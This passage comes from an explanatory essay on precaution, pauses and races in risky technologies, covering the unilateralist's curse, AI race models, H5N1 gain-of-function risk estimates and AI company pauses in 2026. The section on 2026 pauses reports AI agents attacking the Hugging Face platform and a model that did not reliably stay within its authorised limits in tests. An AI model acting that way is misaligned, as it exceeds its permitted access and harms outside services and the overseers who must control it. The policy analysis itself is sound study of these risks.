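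The economist William Nordhaus replied that a climate catastrophe would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damage, and an improbably slow reaction to the danger signs by scientists and governments, all together. If each had an independent 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. Nordhaus also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" over countless infinitely bad possibilities.

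His point about danger signs applies well to the climate, which changes over decades, so people have time to adjust, but it would offer little reassurance about a disaster that came without warning.

The infinity also disappears if losses have a limit. Jones gives death a value of zero, so each person can lose at most 6 units a year through extinction. Living on a thousandth of today's consumption would score −993, far worse than death. The infinite result therefore comes from survival in unlimited misery, not from extinction. Rendall reads Weitzman as claiming, more modestly, that a small chance of a very large loss can justifiably dominate a decision.

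Weitzman compared this with fire insurance, and Rendall works through an example in which you are 60% confident in an adviser who says your house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down this year, and 40% confident in another who says 1 in 1,000. Extra insurance costs $200 and would pay $500,000 if the house burned down. The expected payout is $230, so the insurance is worth buying, even though the first adviser, who thinks it is a waste of money, is more likely to be right.

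Expert disagreement about a technology has the same effect as a possible flaw in a safety argument. If you have 90% confidence in experts who put the risk of extinction at one in a million and 10% in experts who put it at 1 in 100, your overall estimate is about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the second group. This is a good argument for caution even if the losses from extinction are finite.

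### When refusing is also dangerous

Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that every option carries risk, including doing nothing. A government that bans a new drug protects people from its side effects but exposes them to the disease it treats. Munthe adds that people may need new technology to prevent other extreme disasters, so a ban may itself create an extreme risk.

Leben argues in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* that the possibility of infinite loss counts equally for and against building AI. If AI has a plausible chance of destroying humanity, and that would be an infinite loss, no finite benefit can justify building it. But humanity might also have a plausible chance of dying out because it had no AI to protect it. Leben concludes that the two infinite losses cancel out, leaving only the ordinary benefits, which favour building AI.

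This reply works against people who insist that the loss is infinite, but it fails if the loss is finite. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% if people build the AI and 2% if they do not. The dangers do not cancel, because building the AI adds three percentage points to the risk. Precaution would favour building it only if these figures were reversed.

Taleb and colleagues answer the charge of paralysis by arguing that their principle does not apply to crossing the road, because a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic kills only himself and others can learn from the mistake. They also prefer removing the cause of a threat to adding precautions, which can create new dangers. This works for a dangerous crop, but nobody can stop an asteroid by giving up an activity, and a system for deflecting one could also be dangerous in the wrong hands.

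Research into the dangers has drawbacks too. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, worries that if extinction is bad enough, people could justify spending every available resource on investigating each possible cause. He calls the drawbacks of caution the "price of precaution", which includes the money spent on research, any dangers the research creates, and the benefits people lose while they wait.

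One of his solutions is that people who have a good enough option should be willing to give up much more to avoid riskier ones. The narrow AI for medical research that Jones suggests would be such an option if it could cure most diseases safely. If only a more powerful AI could cure them, people would lose far more by refusing it.

### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that demanding proof of safety can make people less safe. He compared technology to jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over a lifetime. He thought that people discover most dangers only by trying things, and that they learn from small mistakes how to correct larger ones. Trying things also makes societies richer and more knowledgeable, so they cope better with dangers that nobody predicted. If regulators allow no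 trial without a guarantee against error, people lose all of this protection.

Wildavsky thought advance precautions worked well when people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it. Otherwise, he preferred to build a general ability to recover.

Max More, a philosopher who favours using technology to enhance human abilities, turned a similar view into a "proactionary principle" in 2004. It places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology, and requires them to count the benefits a restriction would prevent. More also wanted decision-makers to give irreversible harm priority over temporary harm, but he did not shift the burden of proof.

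Trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it, and can correct its cause before it does much more damage. Suppose a new technology has five hidden faults, each with a 2% chance of causing an accident in any year. If every accident kills ten people and engineers then remove the fault, the faults can kill at most 50 people. If any one accident would destroy civilisation, nobody can correct a fault after it causes an accident, and the chance of surviving the first ten years is only 36%.

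Wildavsky's appeal to recovery fails in the same way, because wealth and knowledge do not help after extinction. His argument is sound for most technologies. People can apply it even to dangerous ones at an early stage, for example by testing a weakened virus before a deadly one. But these small trials must be harmless and must reveal the faults that would appear at full scale. Byrnes worries that safe tests of AGI may not reveal those faults.

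### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom rejects the idea that refusing AI is the safe choice. He answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds it by arguing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive. He makes the same point by comparing the choice to heart surgery for a patient who would otherwise live only a few more months.

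Taleb and colleagues liken defending modified crops as a remedy for hunger to urging poor people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that hunger has other causes and that ordinary supplements could treat vitamin deficiency. The choice between this comparison and that of a dying patient therefore depends largely on whether a safer remedy exists, since a dying patient may have none.

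Bostrom's comparison also allows for delay, because a patient might wait for a more skilful surgeon. As in the timing models, how bad it is to wait depends on whether the patient is an individual or humanity as a whole. Over ten years, the average person alive today has about a 22% chance of dying, while humanity has only a 1% chance of being destroyed if the background risk of existential catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year. The comparison is therefore a much better argument against refusing AI permanently than against postponing it.

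The comparison with surgery also makes launching a superintelligence look more familiar than it is. A heart surgeon can tell a patient how many earlier patients survived, but there is no such record for superintelligence because nobody has launched one. The first launch would put everyone at risk at once.

### How restraint differs from a reliability standard

People who demand restraint and people who demand reliability would often both call for stopping until the evidence improves, but they differ in what they would do next.

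| Question | Jonas | Taleb and colleagues | Reliability standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when evidence is missing? | Do not proceed if disaster is a well-grounded possibility | Do not proceed if the harm could be global and irreversible | Do not proceed until the evidence meets the standard |
| Who has to prove their case? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Do benefits count? | Improvements never justify the wager | Not when ruin is possible | They rarely change the limit, but costs affect how much further to reduce the risk |
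| Do background hazards count? | They do not give permission to stake humanity | Rarely | They count if the limit is on total risk |
| What would permit the technology? | Showing that the disaster is not a real possibility | Near-certainty of safety, or keeping any harm local | Showing that the risk is below the limit |

Whether background hazards are counted can reverse a decision. Suppose a technology has a one-off 1% risk of existential catastrophe but would end a background hazard of 0.1% a year. The chance of catastrophe over the next century is about 9.5% without the technology and 1% with it. Someone who limits the total risk to humanity should prefer to use it. Jonas would refuse, as would a regulator who limits the risk from each technology to Compton's three in a million.

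If researchers lowered the risk of this technology from 1% to one in ten million, and everyone trusted their evidence, the regulator would allow it. Jonas would still refuse as long as the disaster remained a well-grounded possibility, because he objects to the wager itself, not its odds. The regulator's restraint therefore lasts only until the technology meets the reliability standard, unlike the absolute restraint that Jonas's principle requires.

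Bertrand similarly distinguishes Jonas's position from the precautionary principle. Precautionary measures are provisional, and governments adjust them as scientists learn more. Jonas believed that people would never resolve the uncertainty about such powerful technologies, so more research would not release them from the duty.

Postponing a launch until its risk is shown to be low enough can look the same as refusing it outright for a long time. If a developer had to prove by trials alone that the risk of a launch was below three in a million, it would need about a million launches without a catastrophe. Nobody can meet that condition, so it works like a ban. But a conditional rule still gives researchers something to aim for, such as a theory that predicts how the system will behave. Under an absolute rule, the only useful finding would be that the danger was never real.

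### A ban with no end date

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban that, as Bostrom describes it, would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better AI algorithms. They argue that developers cannot precisely choose the goals of the AI systems they train, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and that nobody would get a second attempt. They conclude that people must not build a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding.

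That reasoning depends on a very high probability of disaster and on developers' current methods, so it would no longer apply if researchers learned to build a superintelligence safely, whereas Jonas's argument still would. Someone who accepts that the risk is so high does not need Jonas's principle to oppose launching, because even Bostrom's go/no-go model favours never launching at a fixed risk of 99%.

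The proposed treaty, however, has no time limit. In a footnote, Bostrom observes that those proposing it nevertheless seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest using genetic engineering to create exceptionally intelligent people who could help humanity through the transition.

The earlier timing rule shows how a conditional ban could last so long. Suppose the launch risk starts at 99% and the background hazards are the same as before.

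| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Best wait, hazard of individual death | Best wait, hazard of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 years | 46 years |
| 1% | 33 years | 239 years |

If progress is slow and humanity's survival counts in the decision, the best wait is longer than anyone now alive can expect to live. For those people, the ban would be permanent in practice, even if its supporters intend to lift it one day. Bostrom's objection to the ban is therefore serious on the person-affecting view.

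The treaty's supporters could make clear that the ban is conditional by specifying the maximum risk at which it would end, the kind of evidence required, and who would judge that evidence. Without such terms, a future government could keep the ban after the danger had passed, or abandon it under pressure while the danger remained.

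## Whether restraint holds when many parties can build the technology

A treaty with clear terms for ending a ban would still have to bind everyone able to build the technology, because one developer's waiting protects nobody if another goes ahead. How well restraint works therefore depends on how many parties could proceed and what each would lose by stopping.

### One mistaken optimist is enough

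Suppose ten laboratories could each run an experiment that would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the experiment safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each of N parties has a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts on it is

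1 − (1 − p)^N.

With twenty laboratories instead of ten, the probability rises to 88%. Nobody in the model is selfish or prone to optimism. The group still acts too often because the laboratory with the highest estimate of the benefits decides what happens, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

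In 1859, many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two from England for hunting and reportedly said they "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

One remedy is to require agreement from several parties before anyone may act.

| Rule for the ten laboratories | Chance that the harmful experiment goes ahead |
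|---|---|
| Any one may proceed | 65% |
| At least two must approve | 26% |
| At least three must approve | 7% |
| A majority must approve | 1 in 6,800 |

*Calculated for independent errors of 10% each.*

A vote helps much less if the laboratories' errors have a common cause, such as a flawed study that all ten trust. A vote may also be impossible, because the parties may not know who the others are, or because discussing the experiment would reveal the dangerous information. In that case, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each party go ahead only if it thinks a majority would agree.

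Vetoes create the opposite problem. If ten countries must all ratify a good treaty, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 65% chance of failing. A ban that needs every capable country to join is therefore fragile even when all of them mean well.

Scientists have sometimes acted together to pause risky research. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

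The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied their peers have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly. The objection is also weaker for technologies that could end civilisation, because nobody would be left to record a unilateral decision that did so.

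### When rivals keep going

Competition can undermine restraint even when everyone agrees about the danger. Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, imagines a scientist who could study how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. The expected result is a net loss of 2,500 lives, so she should not start the project if nobody else could do it.

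Douglas points out that if somebody else might run the project anyway, refusing only replaces one risk with another. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will run it when she refuses, refusing has an expected loss of 2,000 lives. Her restraint then saves an expected 500 lives, rather than the 2,500 it would save if nobody else would run the project.

If she could forestall the rival by building a more carefully designed version with a 4% chance of leading to an attack, the expected loss would be 1,500 lives, and going ahead would look better than refusing. Rivals who each believe they are the most careful can all use this argument.

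*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The result depends on whether the potential harm from a catastrophe outweighs the expected benefit of racing. In one situation, both countries would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that if it pauses, the other will race to a risky victory.

A simplified version shows why the severity of a catastrophe matters. Suppose two countries each value winning the race at 10 and losing it at −10. If either country races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both equally. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

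| What the two countries do | Our expected result if catastrophe costs 40 | Our expected result if catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| We race, they pause | 2.5 | −6.5 |
| Both race | −6 | −15 |
| We pause, they race | −14.5 | −23.5 |

*An invented example. The 15% risk is the figure used in the 2026 model.*

If the loss from a catastrophe is 40, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had both paused. If the loss is 100, neither country wants to race if the other has paused. A mutual pause can then last, but only while each country believes the other has stopped.

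Greater danger does not encourage restraint once that belief is gone. When the other country is racing, our payoff is 8.5 higher if we race too, whether the harm from a catastrophe is set at 40 or 100, because we suffer it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion with a more elaborate model of investment timing, which has a "suicide region" where rational rivals deploy a technology early even though its expected value is negative. Higher shared risk enlarges this region, and in the model even a serious accident that proved the danger real would not stop the race.

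Showing that winning is worth less than it appears can weaken the incentive to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that several independent catastrophes could follow from AI, some of them long after a country has built a system that does what the country wants. The winner would still face misuse and other dangers, so the race is not winner-takes-all. In the example, if the value of winning and the harm from losing are both halved, a country no longer gains by racing against one that has paused, even if the harm from a catastrophe is only 40.

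### Building the protection first

Differential technological development, a middle course between stopping and racing, means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, the order can still matter.

Suppose that a cheap way to make a deadly virus will appear in 10 years and a vaccine against it in 15, and that each year between the two carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 5%. If governments delayed the method by two years and brought the vaccine forward by three, the period of danger would disappear.

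This approach needs less cooperation than a ban, because one country can develop a vaccine without asking its rivals to stop anything. But companies have too little reason to pay for protection that benefits everyone. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggests new financial instruments or taxes on harmful technologies, possibly including an "AI danger tax". He acknowledges that such a tax would have to account for the difference between past harm and possible future harm.

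Protective technologies can also be hard to tell from dangerous ones. Lasers that enrich uranium could make fuel for power stations or for bombs. A ban would mainly stop companies that obey the law, while a government that wanted bombs might ignore it. Differential development is most convincing for technologies that are clearly protective, such as systems that detect disease outbreaks early.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

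In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn beneficial technologies and mixed ones, but the urn might also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless people govern the world very differently. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade, so it need not be an existential catastrophe.

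Nielsen quotes the three features of the present world that Bostrom thinks make it vulnerable. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly doing something nearly everyone condemns. No world authority can reliably solve problems that require all countries to cooperate. And people have many different motives, so a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

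Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb cheaply. Nielsen notes that this is less absurd than it sounds, since the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 to buy as electricity. Bombs are hard to make mainly because the materials are scarce, and nobody could have known that before understanding the physics.

If such a technology existed, the threat of punishment would not be enough. Police in every country would have to stop almost every attempt in advance. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device that records them constantly while software looks for suspicious behaviour. He says the danger is a reason to strengthen surveillance and global government, but he does not say that the extreme version would be desirable overall.

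Critics reply that a state with these powers could cause an existential catastrophe by becoming a permanent tyranny. Suppose dangerous inventions carry a hazard of 0.5% a year, and surveillance would prevent nine-tenths of it. If the surveillance state had a 0.5% yearly chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total hazard would rise to 0.55%. Nobody has reliable figures for either danger, but governments have killed millions of their own citizens, and one that could watch everyone could crush its opponents more easily.

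More limited defences may also be enough. Better vaccines and protective equipment could make an engineered virus survivable without constant surveillance of every biologist. Manheim argues that civilisation might also collapse because many individually harmless technologies had together made it fragile, and no search for dangerous inventors would prevent that. Nielsen thinks it is an open question whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true, but that it is unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

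### Making bird flu more transmissible

Influenza research illustrates these problems. The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. Around 2011, two teams set out to learn which genetic changes would let it spread between mammals, so that health authorities could watch for those changes in wild viruses. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* identifies their leaders as Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Fouchier's altered virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans.

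When the teams tried to publish, a US advisory board asked them to wait because terrorists might use the details. In early 2012, flu researchers from several countries announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the pause lasted more than eight months. Both teams' papers appeared that year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger of accidents using data from US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment.

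| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A worker catches the virus | 0.2% per laboratory-year (4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years) |
| The infection spreads worldwide | 5% to 60% |
| Work in one laboratory causes a pandemic | 0.01% to 0.1% a year |
| Share of the world's population infected | 24% to 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% to 60% |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year |

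They put the death toll of a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. The 2 million figure looks like a mistake, since their inputs give about 17 million, which also fits their lower figure for expected deaths. Even 1.4 billion deaths would leave most of humanity alive, so these are not estimates of extinction risk.

Lipsitch and Inglesby offered the calculation as an illustration and gave reasons its result might be too high or too low. Flu laboratories often take extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include some at other safety levels, and laboratories in other countries may have lower standards.

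They also argued that the proper comparison is with other research the money could fund, not with doing nothing. Scientists could not reliably predict from a virus's mutations whether it would cause a pandemic. One mutation associated with greater danger was found in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus but did not make them deadlier or more transmissible.

### Why Fouchier's estimate was so much lower

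Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, replied that figures for ordinary laboratories did not apply to his. His staff handled animals in pairs, kept experiments inside sealed cabinets, wore masks and were vaccinated against the virus. Klotz (2015) recounts in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* that Fouchier put the yearly chance of an infection at 1 in 10 million per worker. With ten workers, that is 1 in a million for the laboratory, 2,000 times lower than the 0.2% figure.

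Part of the gap comes from the infection records. Fouchier started from a rate of about 1 in 70,000 a year for each person working in laboratories of this type. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected in *Reply to “Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets”* that many people with access to a laboratory spend little time in it. They preferred records from a US government institute that counted hours of work and showed about one infection for every 100 years of full-time work, which is 700 times Fouchier's starting rate.

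The rest comes from the extra precautions, which would have to make his laboratory about 140 times safer to get from 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 10 million. Official inspectors had approved the laboratory's procedures, but an inspection cannot measure an improvement of that size.

Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that US laboratories handling dangerous pathogens had reported no accidental viral infections from 2004 to 2010. But by the 3/n rule, 2,044 laboratory-years without an infection would rule out only rates above about 0.15% a year, close to their original figure. They added that accidental infections had occurred in high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and that many infections go unreported.

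Fouchier's figure also depends on his argument being right. If there were a 1% chance that his precautions made no difference and the 0.2% rate applied, this alone would add a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000, twenty times his estimate. His strongest reply was that many of the objections apply equally to research on natural pathogens. That is true of the chance of infection, but a virus altered to spread more easily could do more damage once it escaped.

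Even if Fouchier was right about his own laboratory, his precautions could not protect people from a less careful one that repeated the published work. If ten laboratories did such work for ten years, each with the ordinary 0.2% chance of an infection per year, the chance of at least one infection would be 18%.

### From a funding pause to a funding ban

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread between mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. Disease surveillance and vaccine programmes could continue, but the rule may have covered eighteen projects at the National Institutes of Health. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review such projects individually.

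An executive order in May 2025 called for stricter rules, but the White House missed its own deadline, as Reason (2025) reported. The new policy came out on 28 July 2026. It bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in specified ways, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the policy specifies seven outcomes, including easier transmission, resistance to treatment and the reconstruction of an extinct pathogen.

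The earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new ones are based on an experiment's possible consequences, as Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). They also restrict a category of research abroad, which matters because NIH funded both H5N1 teams, including the one in Rotterdam. Officials will monitor the use of AI in hazardous biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but the policy does not ban it.

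Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) oppose the ban, warning that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Whether they are right depends on how much of the same knowledge safer research could provide, the question Lipsitch and Inglesby raised.

The ban's reach is also limited. Privately funded researchers may face new oversight and reporting rules, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*, but the US government cannot withdraw funding from a laboratory that another government funds. In the earlier ten-laboratory example, persuading five to stop would only lower the chance that at least one proceeds from 65% to 41%.

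### Mirror bacteria

Restraint may be easier before anyone has invested heavily in a technology. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, and all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that keep bacteria in check might be unable to infect it, so it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants.

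The scientists thought a mirror cell was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to build one unless new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Their appeal has no legal force, but it has two advantages that the flu moratorium lacked. No laboratory was close to building a mirror cell, and many of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which researchers can make without one. A rule based on consequences could in principle cover mirror cells, which a list of known pathogens could not include because none exist.

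### AI companies that paused in 2026

AI developers have much more to lose by stopping. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. As in the race example, a company loses less by pausing if nobody can overtake it, and its pause achieves less if somebody else builds the same system anyway.

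OpenAI paused some of its work only after its own systems had caused trouble. In August, after its AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face, it announced a two-week halt to some training of its latest models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after further incidents, it paused other training and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

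These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while without a law or treaty requiring it. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop because of a danger that had not yet appeared, and they did not bind any other developer.

Dario Amodei addressed that problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, which a company can do on its own, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Coordinating the industry's pace requires other companies to cooperate.

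The US government has not offered to coordinate restraint. In late September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. He and six technology companies then signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026). The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This could help each see what the other is doing, but it does not require either to slow down.

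### How a pause can backfire

Even a pause that many parties accept can do harm. Bostrom lists fourteen ways an AI pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The cases of restraint described here are relevant to about half of them.

| Way a pause can backfire | Evidence from these cases |
|---|---|
| Work continues elsewhere | A US funding ban cannot stop research that other governments pay for, and OpenAI's pauses stopped only OpenAI |
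| A short pause turns into a long one | The 60-day flu pause lasted over eight months, but the 1974 DNA moratorium ended once scientists had agreed on guidelines |
| Badly designed rules slow useful work | Some experts fear the 2026 pathogen rules will do this |
| The world stays exposed to dangers the technology could reduce | The same experts expect less protection against natural outbreaks |
| No disaster follows, so people stop believing warnings | The H5N1 experiments caused no pandemic, though even the higher estimates made one unlikely in any given year |
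| Some parties to an agreement cheat | The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly kept a large programme |
| Enforcement leads to tyranny | None of these pauses needed strict enforcement, but the surveillance Bostrom describes would carry this risk |

The cases provide much less evidence about his other warnings. A pause might come too early, cause a recession, or drive some campaigners to violence. It might exempt the armed forces and so move AI into military hands, or make governments compete harder by drawing their attention to the technology's importance. AI companies might also unite against the people who warn of danger.

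His remaining worry is an overhang. If companies stop training new models but chips and algorithms keep improving, AI could advance in a sudden, more dangerous leap when the pause ends. Pauses of a few weeks, like OpenAI's in August, are too short to test this, but a ban lasting decades would make the overhang a serious problem.

The danger also depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom thinks a pause does the least harm when the leading developer uses some of its lead to make its system safer. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most, while the best pauses in his models often last from months to a few years. A developer with a four-month lead could complete only a third of a one-year pause before a rival caught up.

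A government moratorium could last longer, but it would increase the risk of bureaucracy and of the work moving into the military. A worldwide prohibition could prevent developers from moving abroad, but it would be the hardest to end and might require the strongest enforcement.

Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China if neither is ahead when dangerous systems are close. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. In the race example, such an agreement would help most if a catastrophe means a loss of 100, because each country then wants to pause as long as it can see that the other has stopped. If the loss is only 40, each would still gain an expected 2.5 by cheating, so the agreement would also need penalties larger than that.
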